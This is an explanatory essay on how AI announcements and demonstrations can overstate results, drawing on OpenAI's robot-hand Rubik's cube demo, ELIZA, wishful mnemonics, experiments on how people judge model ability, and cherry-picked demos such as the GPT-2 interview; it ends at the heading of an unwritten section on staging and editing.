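# Whether AI announcements overstate what was achieved

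## What an AI announcement says, implies and tests

Companies and laboratories announce new results in artificial intelligence (AI) through blog posts, videos, research papers and press briefings, often all on the same day. For decades critics have charged that such announcements show one narrow success and let the audience conclude that the system can do much more. A robot hand that OpenAI, which later released ChatGPT, presented in 2019 is a useful first case because OpenAI published enough detail for outsiders to compare the impression the announcement gave with the measurements.

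### A robot hand and a Rubik's cube

On October 15, 2019, OpenAI released a short film and a blog post, *Solving Rubik's Cube with a robot hand* (2019), about a five-fingered robot hand. The post included an unedited, real-time clip of a full solve. OpenAI wrote that it had trained two neural networks, programs that learn from practice instead of following hand-written rules, "to solve the Rubik's Cube with a human-like robot hand". In other tests, the hand kept going when someone prodded the cube with a stuffed giraffe. Irpan (2019), a blogger with experience of similar robot-training methods, transcribed part of the film's narration. "We don't tell it how the hand needs to move the cube," the narrator says, and adds that the system has to learn about friction, gravity and weight by itself.

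Many people took this to mean that the machine had taught itself the puzzle. The Washington Post reported in a headline, reproduced in The Next Web's *Why a robot that can solve Rubik's Cube one-handed has the AI community at war*, that the hand had learned to solve the cube "on its Own – Just Like A Human", and later printed a correction. Two months after the announcement, the school magazine Upfront was still telling pupils, in *Robot vs. Rubik's Cube*, that the team had built a computer system able to "learn to solve the cube largely on its own". Published mistakes and critics' complaints are the main evidence of what the audience believed; a survey of viewers would have been better evidence.

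*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019), the research paper behind the film, describes a result that was narrower and, to roboticists, more interesting. A conventional program, Kociemba's algorithm, worked out the moves. The hand received them one at a time as small goals, each of which was either to turn the top face by 90 degrees or to flip the cube to bring another face to the top. The neural networks learned to see and handle the cube in a simulator. The control network was trained by reinforcement learning, or trial and error with a reward for success, while the software kept widening the range of sizes, weights and frictions it had to cope with. The team then transferred the trained networks to a real hand. OpenAI had solved the cube in simulation by July 2017, two months into the project, but took more than two more years to solve it with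 a physical hand.

The sensing was more specialized than the film suggested. Three cameras tracked the cube's position, and a motion-capture system tracked the fingertips. The team got its best results when it measured the angles of the six faces with Bluetooth sensors inside a modified cube.

The team ran ten trials of each version of the system. In every trial, the hand started with a solved cube and had to scramble it using the same sequence of 26 quarter-turns. This is as hard as solving a scrambled cube and needed much less setup. A trial ended when the hand dropped the cube or spent 128 seconds on one goal without achieving it. The best version, which used the sensor cube, got at least halfway in six of its ten trials and finished the sequence in two. With cameras alone, it got halfway in two trials and never finished.

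OpenAI's post reported these results as success rates of 60% for simpler scrambles and 20% for a "maximally difficult" one. Akkaya and colleagues had generated the "maximally difficult" scramble at random, using the software of the World Cube Association, which governs cube-solving competitions. It was 26 quarter-turns long, the most that any position of the cube needs, but only about three positions need that many. Ten trials are also very few, so two successes are compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%.

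Genesis AI's *GENE-26.5* (2026) describes a two-handed robot that solves a cube, cracks eggs with one hand and pipettes liquids, all with one model. Genesis AI discloses that it still uses an external solver for the cube moves, but gives no success rate for the cube. *Dexterous robot hand learns the delicate art of silk embroidery* (Kardoudi, 2026) reports on a hand that splits silk strands, threads needles and stitches. In October, Lee (2026), in *How Atlas' Four Finger Robot Hand Gets Superhuman Grip and Control*, quoted the magazine IEEE Spectrum's judgment that hands built to the size and shape of a human one are for now good only for research and demonstrations.

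### Three kinds of claim

An AI announcement can involve three kinds of claim. The *tested claim* is what the reported evidence supports under the conditions in which the researchers gathered it. The *stated claim* is what the announcement literally says. The *implied claim* is what a typical reader concludes, whether or not the announcement says so. An *overstatement* is a stated or implied claim that goes beyond the tested one.

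| | Implied claim | Stated claim | Tested claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the moves | The system taught itself the puzzle | Neural networks "solve the Rubik's Cube"; Kociemba's algorithm picks the steps | The algorithm chose the moves and the hand carried them out |
| Sensing the cube | The success rates hold for an ordinary cube | 60% and 20%, with no mention of sensors beside the figures | 60% and 20% with the sensor cube; 20% and 0% with cameras alone |
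| Disturbances | The hand copes with whatever happens to it | It performs "most flips and face rotations" under every disturbance tried | It managed several under each; the team kept no count |
| Wider ability | Robots will soon do manual work of all kinds | OpenAI believes such training "lays the foundation for general-purpose robots" | One hand turned a block and a cube |

Most of the public dispute concerned the first row and was largely about the verb "solve", which can mean working out the answer to a puzzle or physically moving the pieces into place. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, posted a comparison of what OpenAI "say and imply" with what it had done. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, complained of "bad faith criticism". Both sides had interests at stake. The Next Web noted that Marcus ran a robotics company and had a new book out, and that OpenAI had just received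 a billion dollars from Microsoft.

Irpan thought the solver was a side issue, and the measurements support this view. Kociemba's algorithm does not make the cube easier to hold, and OpenAI named it in the post, though not in the video. The sensors matter more, because without them the success rate on the easier scrambles falls from 60% to 20%. Irpan could not find anywhere in the post where OpenAI linked the 60% figure to the special cube, but still believed that the company had acted in good faith and had simplified too much. The definition of overstatement deliberately leaves out motive, because a reader can check whether a claim goes beyond the evidence without knowing why it was made.

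The same distinctions apply to the systems that most announcements are now about. A *language model* is a neural network that learns from a very large amount of text to predict what comes next. Further training turns it into a system that answers questions and follows instructions. An *agent* is typically a language model with access to tools, such as a web browser or a programming environment, that takes many steps towards a goal with little supervision. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems. When a company announces a benchmark result, the tested claim is that the system achieved a certain score on those tasks under particular conditions. The implied claim is usually that the system has the skill in the benchmark's name, such as mathematics or programming.

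### Invited inference

Marcus also popularised the term "invited inference" for the step from the stated claim to the implied one. In *An Epidemic of AI Misinformation*, a 2019 essay for the online magazine The Gradient, Marcus wrote that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, often argued this way, and gave its papers on the board game Go and the video game StarCraft as examples. According to Marcus, the laboratory presented its work as progress on grand challenges and said almost nothing about limits, which let readers suppose that the same techniques ought to solve other grand challenges too.

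The term comes from linguistics, where it describes a conclusion that a sentence suggests but does not strictly state. "If you mow the lawn, I'll pay you" leads most hearers to think they will not be paid unless they mow it, although the speaker has not said so. A speaker who relies on this can always claim to have meant only the literal words.

The strength of the inference depends on how alike the two problems are, and Marcus's complaint was that Go and conversation differ. A program can generate all the practice data it needs by playing Go against itself millions of times. Conversation has no such simulator, so Marcus thought success at Go was weak evidence about language. The robot hand also invited an inference, though Marcus did not use that phrase for it. OpenAI showed fingers managing a difficult object and named general-purpose robots as the aim, leaving viewers to connect the two.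 Ken Goldberg, a Berkeley roboticist who had commented on drafts of the work, told Wired that people would watch the video and expect the hand to shuffle cards next. An invited inference may still turn out to be true, but nobody has yet given the evidence for it.

### Four different faults

People who complain of "hype" may mean any of four things, and each calls for a different remedy.

A statement about AI can be false, as when The Economist published an interview with GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, in November 2019 and described the answers as "unedited". Marcus reported in The Gradient that a journalist had chosen each answer from five for its coherence and humour. The false statement was The Economist's, not OpenAI's. Such errors damage an argument the most and are the easiest to correct, but the correction may reach far fewer people. An economist who had praised the interview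 on Twitter posted a correction, and by Marcus's count the original tweet drew about 75 times as many retweets.

An unsupported statement may well be true, but the evidence given does not establish it. OpenAI's line about "most flips and face rotations" is a small example. "Most" is a claim about quantity, but Akkaya and colleagues wrote that they "do not quantify these experiments", referring to the tests with the giraffe, a rubber glove and a blanket. Reporting a count or using a weaker word would fix the problem.

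A true statement can mislead through what it leaves out. The 60% figure is accurate, but a reader who applies it to a cube from a toy shop will be wrong by a factor of three. This fault is the hardest to argue about because the critic is right about the impression and the announcer is right about the text. Irpan described the film's narration as "consistent with the truth" but open to stronger readings.

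The last fault is to present a forecast as if it were a result. Around 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural-network methods behind modern AI, predicted that the technology would outperform radiologists within five years. But he also compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote who is "already over the edge of the cliff" and has not looked down, as if the prediction had already come true. Marcus objected in 2019 that the technology had not replaced a single radiologist. This is a better objection to the comparison than to the prediction, because outperforming radiologists at a task is different from replacing them, and the five years were not yet up. OpenAI was more careful about the robot hand, writing "we believe" before its sentence about general-purpose robots. A year later it closed its robotics programme because it lacked data.

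### Four questions inside one charge

The charge that AI announcements mislead also bundles together several questions, and a person can consistently answer yes to one and no to another.

The cube announcement implied more than was tested, and the row on sensing quantifies the gap.

The main parties disagree about whether the error runs consistently in one direction, and a single case cannot settle the question. Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who wrote *Rebooting AI* (2019) together, hold that researchers and the press routinely inflate narrow results, although Marcus grants that people underrated the transistor when it was new. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna go further. In *The AI Con* (2025), they treat hype as an industry's sales talk and aim to make the public "resistant" to it. Samuel Bowman, a researcher on language models, warns of the opposite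 error, in which experts understate what the systems can do. Critics do make that mistake. Marcus wrote in his 2019 essay that the world was "a long way from machines that can hold natural conversations", and ChatGPT appeared three years later.

The effect may come from viewers' intuitions about people. A person who can solve a cube with one hand can normally also plan the moves, pick up a pen and open a jar, so viewers may credit the machine with all of these abilities. Goldberg's remark about card-shuffling assumes this. But the missing line about the sensors would have misled even a reader who had no expectations about hands, so evidence of a gap does not by itself show what caused it.

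The evidence in an announcement may test some of its claims but not others. Marcus and Davis drew up six questions for readers to ask about any new result, and one of their examples is whether a system that handles a Rubik's cube could also open bottles. OpenAI's experiments did test its central technical claim, that practice in simulation can carry over to a real hand. Akkaya and colleagues compared two systems with equal training, one that practised under conditions engineers had set manually and one that practised under conditions the software kept widening. On the real robot, the first completed an average of 1.8 steps before failing and the second 3.8. A version with months of extra training reached 26.8 of the 43 steps in the sequence. The experiments provided little evidence for the larger hope of general-purpose robots, since every object the hand held in them was a block or a cube.

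## How people infer general ability from one performance

Ken Goldberg predicted that viewers would expect OpenAI's robot hand to shuffle cards next. People make this kind of inference about each other every day, often without noticing. It relies on certain skills going together in people, and viewers who apply it to the robot hand have not checked whether the same is true of the machine.

### Performance and competence

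Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who founded the company iRobot and once directed MIT's AI laboratory, describes this inference in *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (MIT Technology Review, 2017). A visitor to a foreign city who gets confident, sensible directions from a stranger assumes that the stranger can also explain how to pay on the bus, and is usually right. The same assumption can fail when a computer labels a photograph "people playing Frisbee in the park". A person who could write that label could also say what shape a Frisbee is, roughly how far someone can throw one, and whether a three-month-old could play. The image-labelling programs of 2017 could not answer questions at all. Brooks calls the labelling *performance* and the wider set of abilities *competence*. People make a mistake when they assume that a machine that performs a task as well as a person also has that person's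 competence.

Brooks (2015), in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*, used chess as an example. By then, dozens of chess programs that ran on a laptop had higher ratings than any human had ever reached. They searched through huge numbers of possible moves, but could not explain why one move was better than another, except that it left the opponent with worse options. A strong human player can generalise, explain and teach. Brooks concluded that the programs fell far short of human competence at chess, and that making them stronger players would not bring them closer to it.

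A present-day chatbot that accepts pictures can answer all of the questions in the Frisbee example. The reasoning still holds, because the image labels of 2017 were not evidence that a machine could answer those questions. Researchers had to build and test that ability separately.

*Rodney Brooks' Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence* later turned the observation into a law: people who see an AI system perform a task immediately estimate its general competence, and the estimate is usually "wildly overinflated". Brooks is an experienced engineer, but he gives no measurements to support this judgement. He also goes further than the distinction allows when he writes that large language models "cannot reason at all". A fluent answer may be weak evidence of reasoning, but it is not evidence that reasoning is absent, and the models' later results in mathematics make such a flat denial hard to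 defend.

### The first-step fallacy

Brooks was writing mainly about what a system can do now. Half a century earlier, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had attacked a similar inference about the future, that an early success is a first step toward general intelligence. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel called this the "first-step fallacy", a term Dreyfus later adopted.

Dreyfus's RAND Corporation paper *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965) reported the same pattern of "early, dramatic success followed by sudden unexpected difficulties" in game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition. Translation was the clearest case. After a researcher built a mechanical dictionary in 1954, many in the field felt that a working translation system was close. Over the next ten years, five US government agencies spent about $16 million on the research without getting one. Bar-Hillel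 explained that researchers had quickly solved many problems, but only the simplest ones, and that the "few" left were very hard.

According to Dreyfus, this kept happening because intelligent activities do not lie on a single scale. He sorted them into four areas: rote association, such as looking up words one at a time; open-ended everyday activity, such as understanding a sentence in context; simple formal problems, such as noughts and crosses, which a machine can work out completely; and complex formal problems, such as chess, which have too many possibilities to work out completely. Programs had succeeded at rote association and simple formal problems, and researchers who believed in one continuous scale expected that success to carry over to the other two areas. Dreyfus compared them to a man who climbs a tree to reach the moon and takes every branch for progress.

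Dreyfus was right that the early programs were poor evidence for what the field was promising, but he was wrong about the limits of digital computers. He thought everyday language was entirely beyond them and that they could manage chess only to a small extent. A digital computer beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and hundreds of millions of people now hold conversations with language models. Like the field he criticized, Dreyfus had extrapolated, inferring a permanent limit from a decade of difficulties. His opponents noticed this at the time. Papert (1968) subtitled his MIT memo replying to Dreyfus, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, "A Budget of Fallacies".

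In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, collected later examples of AI systems being described as first steps. They included IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, its question-answering system Watson, and OpenAI's language model GPT-3, which someone had called a "step toward general intelligence". Deep Blue's way of searching for moves contributed little to later work on language, whereas GPT-3 is a direct ancestor of ChatGPT, so "step" now seems a fair word for it. Nobody could have predicted this difference from the first success alone, because it depended on whether the same method would keep working as engineers made the models larger, which they had to find out by trying.

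### ELIZA, fluent language and human names

People are especially tempted to infer general ability from fluent language. *Roboticist Rodney Brooks on generative AI hype* quotes Brooks as arguing that when people see a model use language well, they conclude that it can reason and is as knowledgeable as anyone. They then conclude that it can do any white-collar job, since those are the jobs that require fluent language.

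People were reading more into programs' sentences than was there long before any program was fluent. Joseph Weizenbaum's *ELIZA* (1966) describes a program he wrote at MIT to hold typed conversations. The program scans a sentence for keywords and tries the patterns that belong to the keyword it finds. One pattern is (0 YOU 0 ME), where 0 stands for any number of words. It divides "It seems that you hate me" into "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". The rule paired with this pattern, (WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU), inserts the third piece into a stock phrase to produce "What makes you think I hate you". The program would handle "admire" or "xyzzy" the same way. If it finds no keyword, it makes an empty remark or returns to something the user typed earlier.

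Weizenbaum had ELIZA imitate a psychotherapist because a therapist can get away with seeming to know almost nothing. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a reason for asking, not that the therapist has never heard of boats. ELIZA's users made the same kind of assumption. Weizenbaum wrote that they themselves supplied the background knowledge, insight and reasoning ability they found in it. In a passage that *How ELIZA's Success Revealed the Pitfalls of Machine Credibility* reproduces, he concluded that it was easy to "create and maintain the illusion of understanding".

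The best-known reaction to Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA was his secretary's. She had watched him work on it for months, but after typing a few sentences to it she asked him to leave the room. *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (2024), from the Eliza Archaeology project, collects his accounts of the incident. In 1976 Weizenbaum wrote that very short exposures to the program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". Later writers called the tendency to see understanding in a computer's words the *ELIZA effect*.

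An anecdote is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion. The secretary knew she was typing to a program, and people want privacy for a diary too, so her request for privacy is better evidence of emotional involvement than of a false belief about what ELIZA could do. The project also found other versions of Weizenbaum's most famous sample conversation in his archive, along with hand-edited records indicating that someone had tidied up the conversation before publication.

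*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) gives a more modest picture from a controlled test, in which interrogators conversed with a person and a machine and had to decide which was the person. They chose ELIZA 23% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, so most of them were not fooled. They chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 more often than the real person when it was told to adopt a humanlike persona. Readers who think a text sounds human can readily apply their ordinary expectations about people to the machine that wrote it, although seeming human is different from seeming capable.

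Human names might strengthen the effect, but there is little evidence that they do. Weizenbaum named ELIZA after the heroine of *Pygmalion*, and companies have since sold systems called Watson and Claude. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) gave panels of three AI advisers human names, photographs of faces and a conversational tone, and compared them with plain panels on three prediction tasks, about income, reoffending and dating. The accuracy of people's decisions did not differ significantly between the two kinds of panel on any task. Only 27 to 31 people per task saw the humanlike panels, too few to rule out a modest effect, and the comparison did not measure what people thought the advisers could do on other tasks.

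In *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) suggest that humanlike features might do little by themselves, since one would not ask most people to calculate a drug dose. To rely on a machine, users must also see it as an authority. Lack and colleagues argue that when a system seems both humanlike and expert, users become more likely to generalise from a narrow success to broad competence, which the paper calls the "fallacy of composition". The researchers have not tested this with an experiment.

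### Wishful mnemonics and the renaming test

Programmers can mislead themselves in a similar way. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, Drew McDermott (1976) made fun of his fellow AI researchers for using "wishful mnemonics", his term for naming parts of a program after the abilities they hoped to produce. A researcher who calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND has assumed what the program was supposed to demonstrate. McDermott advised calling the loop G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone still believed that it carried out some part of understanding.

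Read the Sequences' *Truly Part of You* discusses another of McDermott's examples. A program stores the fact IS-A(HAPPINESS, STATE-OF-MIND), and a reader may feel that it knows something about emotional life. Replacing STATE-OF-MIND with an arbitrary symbol gives IS-A(HAPPINESS, G1073), which McDermott thought "looks much more dubious". Replacing the remaining names gives G1071(G1072, G1073), and nobody could tell that this was about happiness. If this were the program's only fact, a few simple questions would show how little of the apparent knowledge it contained.

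| Question | What the English names suggest | What the program can do |
|---|---|---|
| Is happiness a state of mind? | It knows that it is | It finds the stored link between the two labels |
| Is grief one too? | It could work this out | Nothing, until a programmer enters a second link |
| Can a stone be happy? | It knows that stones have no minds | Nothing, since no link leads from G1073 to stones or minds |

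Replacing the English names in a program does not change its behaviour, because the program never used their meanings. It removes only the meaning that readers had supplied, much as ELIZA's users supplied the insight they saw in its replies.

A verb can suggest general ability, just as a label can. According to Dreyfus's history of computer chess, Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon announced in 1958 that they had "written a program that plays chess". The next year the philosopher Michael Scriven went from stating that "machines now play chess" to claiming that they were "already capable of a good game". The program's few recorded games were legal but poor, and in October 1960 a ten-year-old novice beat it in 35 moves. "Plays chess" is literally true of anyone who moves the pieces according to the rules, but when said of a person it usually also implies some skill.

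Mitchell applied McDermott's complaint to the words people use about finished systems. An IBM executive had said that Watson could "read" all the world's health-care texts in seconds, and IBM claimed on its website that Watson "understands context and nuance in seven languages". Mitchell also found wishful mnemonics in the names researchers gave to benchmarks, such as "Reading Comprehension Dataset" and "General Language Understanding Evaluation". When machines beat the human scores on such tests, the press reported in headlines that computers were getting better than humans at reading. Mitchell expected the reply that these words are just shorthand and that IBM's scientists know Watson does not read as people do. She answered that shorthand can mislead the public and the press, and can unconsciously shape how experts think about their own systems. The headlines are good evidence for her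 claim about the press, but she gave less evidence for her claim about experts.

McDermott's test does not work on the inside of a modern language model, because no programmer creates a HAPPINESS label and attaches one fact to it. The model learns how the word relates to others from an enormous amount of text, and if someone replaced "happiness" with "G1072" throughout that text, it would learn the same relations for the new string. But the test can be applied to the labels that products show users. Many current models write intermediate text before they answer, and products present it as "reasoning" or "thought", or show status messages such as "planning" and "reflecting". If we call it "intermediate text" instead, we can still say that producing it makes the final answers more accurate, as Lack and colleagues accept. The neutral name gives us less reason to think that the text records how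 the model reached its answer, and Lack and colleagues cite several studies showing that it does not always do so.

### What the experiments found

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured how people infer a language model's ability from one answer. They asked people recruited online how likely an unnamed model was to answer a certain question correctly. Each person then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise the estimate. The team collected 18,972 of these judgements, using questions from 79 tasks that ranged from law and chemistry to logic puzzles.

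For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. This is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of Brooks's law, under which any impressive performance should raise expectations across a wide area. People seemed to be selective. A right answer about a television sitcom, for example, was unlikely to change what they expected in arithmetic. They also appeared to react more to wrong answers than to right ones. In a statistical model fitted to the judgements, the average chance that someone would revise an estimate was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

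When people did generalise, they could be badly wrong. Llama-2, a model from Meta, correctly calculated a quantity in an economics problem. People who saw this became more confident that it could do some basic arithmetic, but it could not. It also correctly tracked players swapping positions in a football match, then failed on an almost identical question.

Vafa and colleagues then asked which models best matched people's expectations, and used an invented example to show why the most capable model might not. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. The second model is more capable, but a user who sees its successes may give it all their math problems, and will then get more wrong answers than a user who trusts the first model only with arithmetic.

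To find out whether this happens with real models, they scored each combination of belief and answer. If *b* is a person's confidence, between 0 and 1, that the model will be right, the score is *b* when the model is right and α(1 − *b*) when it is wrong. α sets how much mistakes matter. It corresponds to a user who gives the model a question only when *b* is at least α/(1 + α), which is 50% for α = 1 and 99% for α = 99. They averaged the scores and rescaled them to run from 0 to 1.

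| Model | Score at the 50% threshold | Score at the 99% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7 billion parameters) | 0.466 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70 billion parameters) | 0.512 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 was the best of eight models at the 50% threshold and the worst at 99%. Vafa and colleagues concluded that when mistakes have serious consequences, more capable models can do worse on the tasks people choose for them. Their test supports a more modest claim. At the 99% threshold, almost all the weight falls on wrong answers, so the score is close to people's average doubt about questions the model gets wrong. A score of 0.39 means people were about 61% confident in those answers, and their confidence in GPT-4's wrong answers was only one or two percentage points higher. No one chose tasks for the models, and the beliefs came from BERT, a small language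 model that the team had trained to imitate the survey answers. The firmer finding is that people would have been too confident about the mistakes of all eight models.

*Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, Nature, 2024) compared how hard people expected questions to be with how well successive GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM models answered them, on tasks that included addition, anagrams and geography. The models did better on questions that people found easy, but even on the easiest ones, people could not count on the models to make no mistakes. The newer models also avoided fewer questions and gave more answers that sounded sensible but were wrong, and people checking the answers often missed the errors.

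Newer systems have replaced all of these models, so their error rates are out of date. The way people infer ability may have changed less, or it may have adapted after years of using chatbots. There appears to be no direct replication of either experiment with models from 2025 or 2026. The nearest recent work is *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), a laboratory experiment in which people predicted GPT-4o's choices in economic decisions. Their predictions were closer to human choices than to the model's. The paper also summarises Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), who found that people judge what is hard for language models by what is hard for humans, even where this does not apply.

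This kind of projection can also make people underestimate a machine. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a 2015 experiment in which people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts became especially reluctant to use it, even when they had seen it outperform a human forecaster. In *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing* (2025), readers' scores for the logic of a text depended mainly on what they already believed about AI's ability to reason. One evaluator wrote, "Oops, the first one was written by AI, but I prefer the first one."

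### In defence of the intuition

Judging people by a single performance is sensible, and a small additional experiment by Vafa and colleagues provides some evidence for this. They collected 300 answers from 15 people to school chemistry questions and simple logic puzzles, then had other people predict, from one answer, whether the same person would get another question right. They did the same for language models. The more confident the judges were that a person would answer correctly, the more often that person did. The connection was much less clear for language models. The inference has some value for machines too, since AI systems that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others, but viewers' sense of which abilities go together comes from their experience with people.

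Describing AI in human terms can also be useful. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals, and Lack and colleagues accept that describing a system this way can help people use it and delegate tasks effectively. In one of Mitchell's own examples, David Silver, who led the research on DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, said that the program did not think it would win until towards the end of one match. AlphaGo continually estimated its chance of winning, so "thought it would win" is a short and accurate way to say that the estimate had become favourable. The phrase would mislead only someone who also inferred that AlphaGo could explain its estimate or felt pleased about it.

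Avoiding anthropomorphic language can make a description longer and duller, but it can also make clear that a company is involved. For an experiment on public opinion, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) used two versions of the same texts. In one, recommender systems are "smart engines" that "make predictions" about what a person might want to buy. In the other, they are "complex sets of algorithms" that "companies use to make predictions".

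## Selected examples, staging and hidden human help in demonstrations

A *demonstration* is a performance meant to persuade an audience, unlike an experiment, whose outcome could go against the person who runs it. Viewers can judge the machine only by what the presenter lets them see. The presenter can pick the best of many attempts, arrange the conditions, edit the footage or have a person do part of the work without saying anything false.

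### A train crash in Leicestershire

*Crash!* (Collins and Pinch, 2002) uses a British train crash to explain the distinction. On July 17, 1984, the Central Electricity Generating Board sent an unmanned train at about 100 miles per hour into a steel flask of the kind it used to carry spent nuclear fuel. Millions of people watched on television, and the flask held. The board's chairman, Sir Walter Marshall, told the cameras that anyone who still doubted was "not going to be convinced by anything".

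The engineers already had good reason to expect this result. The CEGB wrote in its brochure and data pack for guests, *Nuclear Fuel Flask Train Crash* (1984), that it had arranged the crash "to demonstrate its confidence" in the transport of spent fuel. Its engineers had crashed scale models, and the flask had stayed intact and watertight every time. The crash looked far more violent than the standard safety test, a nine-metre drop onto a hard surface, but by the board's figures it was the easier test because its peak force would be about half as great. The flask on the track had passed the drop test in March, according to The Railway Magazine's *When British Railways deliberately crashed a train*.

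The crash was still partly an experiment. Critics had asked whether a real flask would behave like a scale model, and only a full-size test could settle this. The engineers fitted the flask with accelerometers, strain gauges and a pressure sensor, so the measurements could have contradicted their predictions. Tso, Vince and Young (2007), in *Smash Hit! Magnox Lesson for Today*, describe the crash as part of a larger programme of tests, which the public remembers less well.

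Marshall took the crash to show that the flasks were safe, but it showed only that one type of flask had survived one kind of impact. Greenpeace UK's *Risks and Hazards Arising in the Transportation of Irradiated Fuel* (2006) identifies prolonged fire as the flasks' greatest weakness. It also notes that another British type had structural walls 90 millimetres thick, compared with about 280 for the type in the crash. Greenpeace campaigns against nuclear power, and its consultants estimated the effects of a fire rather than testing them. But the crash could not have ruled out that danger, however well the flask performed.

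In Collins and Pinch's other case, by contrast, US agencies crashed a remotely controlled airliner in December 1984 to test a fuel designed not to burst into flames, and a fireball engulfed the plane. An audience can learn more from a public test when the presenter risks an embarrassing result.

Technology companies usually take less risk. *Tech* (Eckel, Ernst and Schröter, 2023), a collection on technology demonstrations, includes a study by the sociologist Claude Rosental of a 2020 investment conference in Jerusalem. At a session advertised as "No Pitches, just Wow", a company presented a Wi-Fi box that could detect people's movements. A young actor playing an 80-year-old man walked to a sofa, sat down, got up and fell over. Screens showed the system registering each movement, then alerting the man's son and calling an ambulance. This part lasted three minutes and nine seconds.

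The performance showed what the product was for, but not how many real falls it would miss or how often it would call an ambulance for someone who had dropped onto a sofa. Rosental found that the company had shown a "drastically limited selection" of the product's features, which is normal for such events. He argues that demonstrations are attempts at proof but also bring investors, customers and journalists together. Wally Smith, whose work Rosental cites, interviewed experienced demonstrators and described their performances as a "theatre of use", in which the presenter acts out a future user's work. Smith found that presenters sometimes simulated functions that did not exist yet, or kept to a path through the software that happened to work well.

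### Choosing the best attempt

Selection means showing some attempts and leaving out others because of how they turned out. Suppose a system succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, independently of the others. It fails all *n* attempts with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of getting at least one success to show is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If a system works 20% of the time, a presenter who records five attempts has about a 67% chance of getting at least one good clip (1 − 0.8^5).

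| Success rate per attempt | Chance of a good clip in 5 attempts | In 20 attempts | In 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 5% | 23% | 64% | 99% |
| 20% | 67% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 97% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Selection also makes it harder to tell a good system from a bad one. If the presenter announces a single attempt in advance, a system that works 90% of the time is 4.5 times as likely to succeed as one that works 20% of the time. If both get five attempts and the audience sees only the best, the better system is only about 1.5 times as likely to produce a good clip. With twenty attempts the ratio is 1.01, so the clip barely helps to tell them apart. The viewer doesn't know the *denominator*, the total number of attempts.

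The formula overestimates the effect when failures share a cause. A robot that cannot see black objects will fail to pick up a black cup in all of a hundred attempts, so its maker will have no successful clip to show.

In 2019, The Economist published an interview with GPT-2 in which a journalist chose each answer from five. This selection explains how a model that often became incoherent could seem to sustain an interview. If half of a model's answers make sense, the chance that ten in a row do is about one in a thousand. If someone picks the best of five each time, the chance rises to 73%. These figures are illustrative, since nobody published GPT-2's actual rate.

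Within a week, Marcus drew attention to the selection in an article for The Gradient. Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI had tweeted that the interview "makes sense". When Marcus asked whether he stood by this, Sutskever did not reply. Readers with some technical skill could have checked for themselves, because OpenAI had released the full model earlier that month.

Announcements can also quote judgements selectively. Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, tweeted one judge's comment on an essay that GPT-2 had written for a youth competition. The judge called it "strongly worded" and backed by evidence, though not very original. Another judge wrote that it "does not fundamentally answer the question". Brockman linked to the full story, but people who read only the tweet would not have known how harsh the other judges were.

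Picking the best of several answers can be a fair test if the user will do the same. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who had praised the interview, pointed out to Marcus that people were already using GPT-2 to write jokes. A comedy writer can discard four bad lines to get one good one, so the best of five is what matters, but someone who asks a chatbot about a medicine needs to know how often a single answer is right. Newer chatbots have since replaced GPT-2, and they hold long, coherent conversations without anyone choosing their replies.

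A presenter can also choose the problems in advance. On January 7, 1954, IBM and Georgetown University showed reporters in New York a computer that translated more than sixty Russian sentences into English. An operator who knew no Russian typed them in. IBM disclosed in its press release that the program had only 250 words and six grammar rules. But Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown team, predicted that machine translation in important fields might be achieved within three to five years.

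The team had chosen sentences that suited the program, so it had no need to hide bad translations. Results were worse when researchers moved on to ordinary scientific text. In 1966, an expert committee advising the US government found the 1954 translations more readable than recent ones. It called early results on simple or selected text "deceptively encouraging". Paul Garvin, a linguist on the Georgetown team, replied the following year that the team had clearly specified what the program could handle. This was a fair defence of the claim the team had tested, but not of Dostert's forecast. Today's language models translate unrestricted text between dozens of languages, and anyone can try them on their own sentences.

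### Staging and editing

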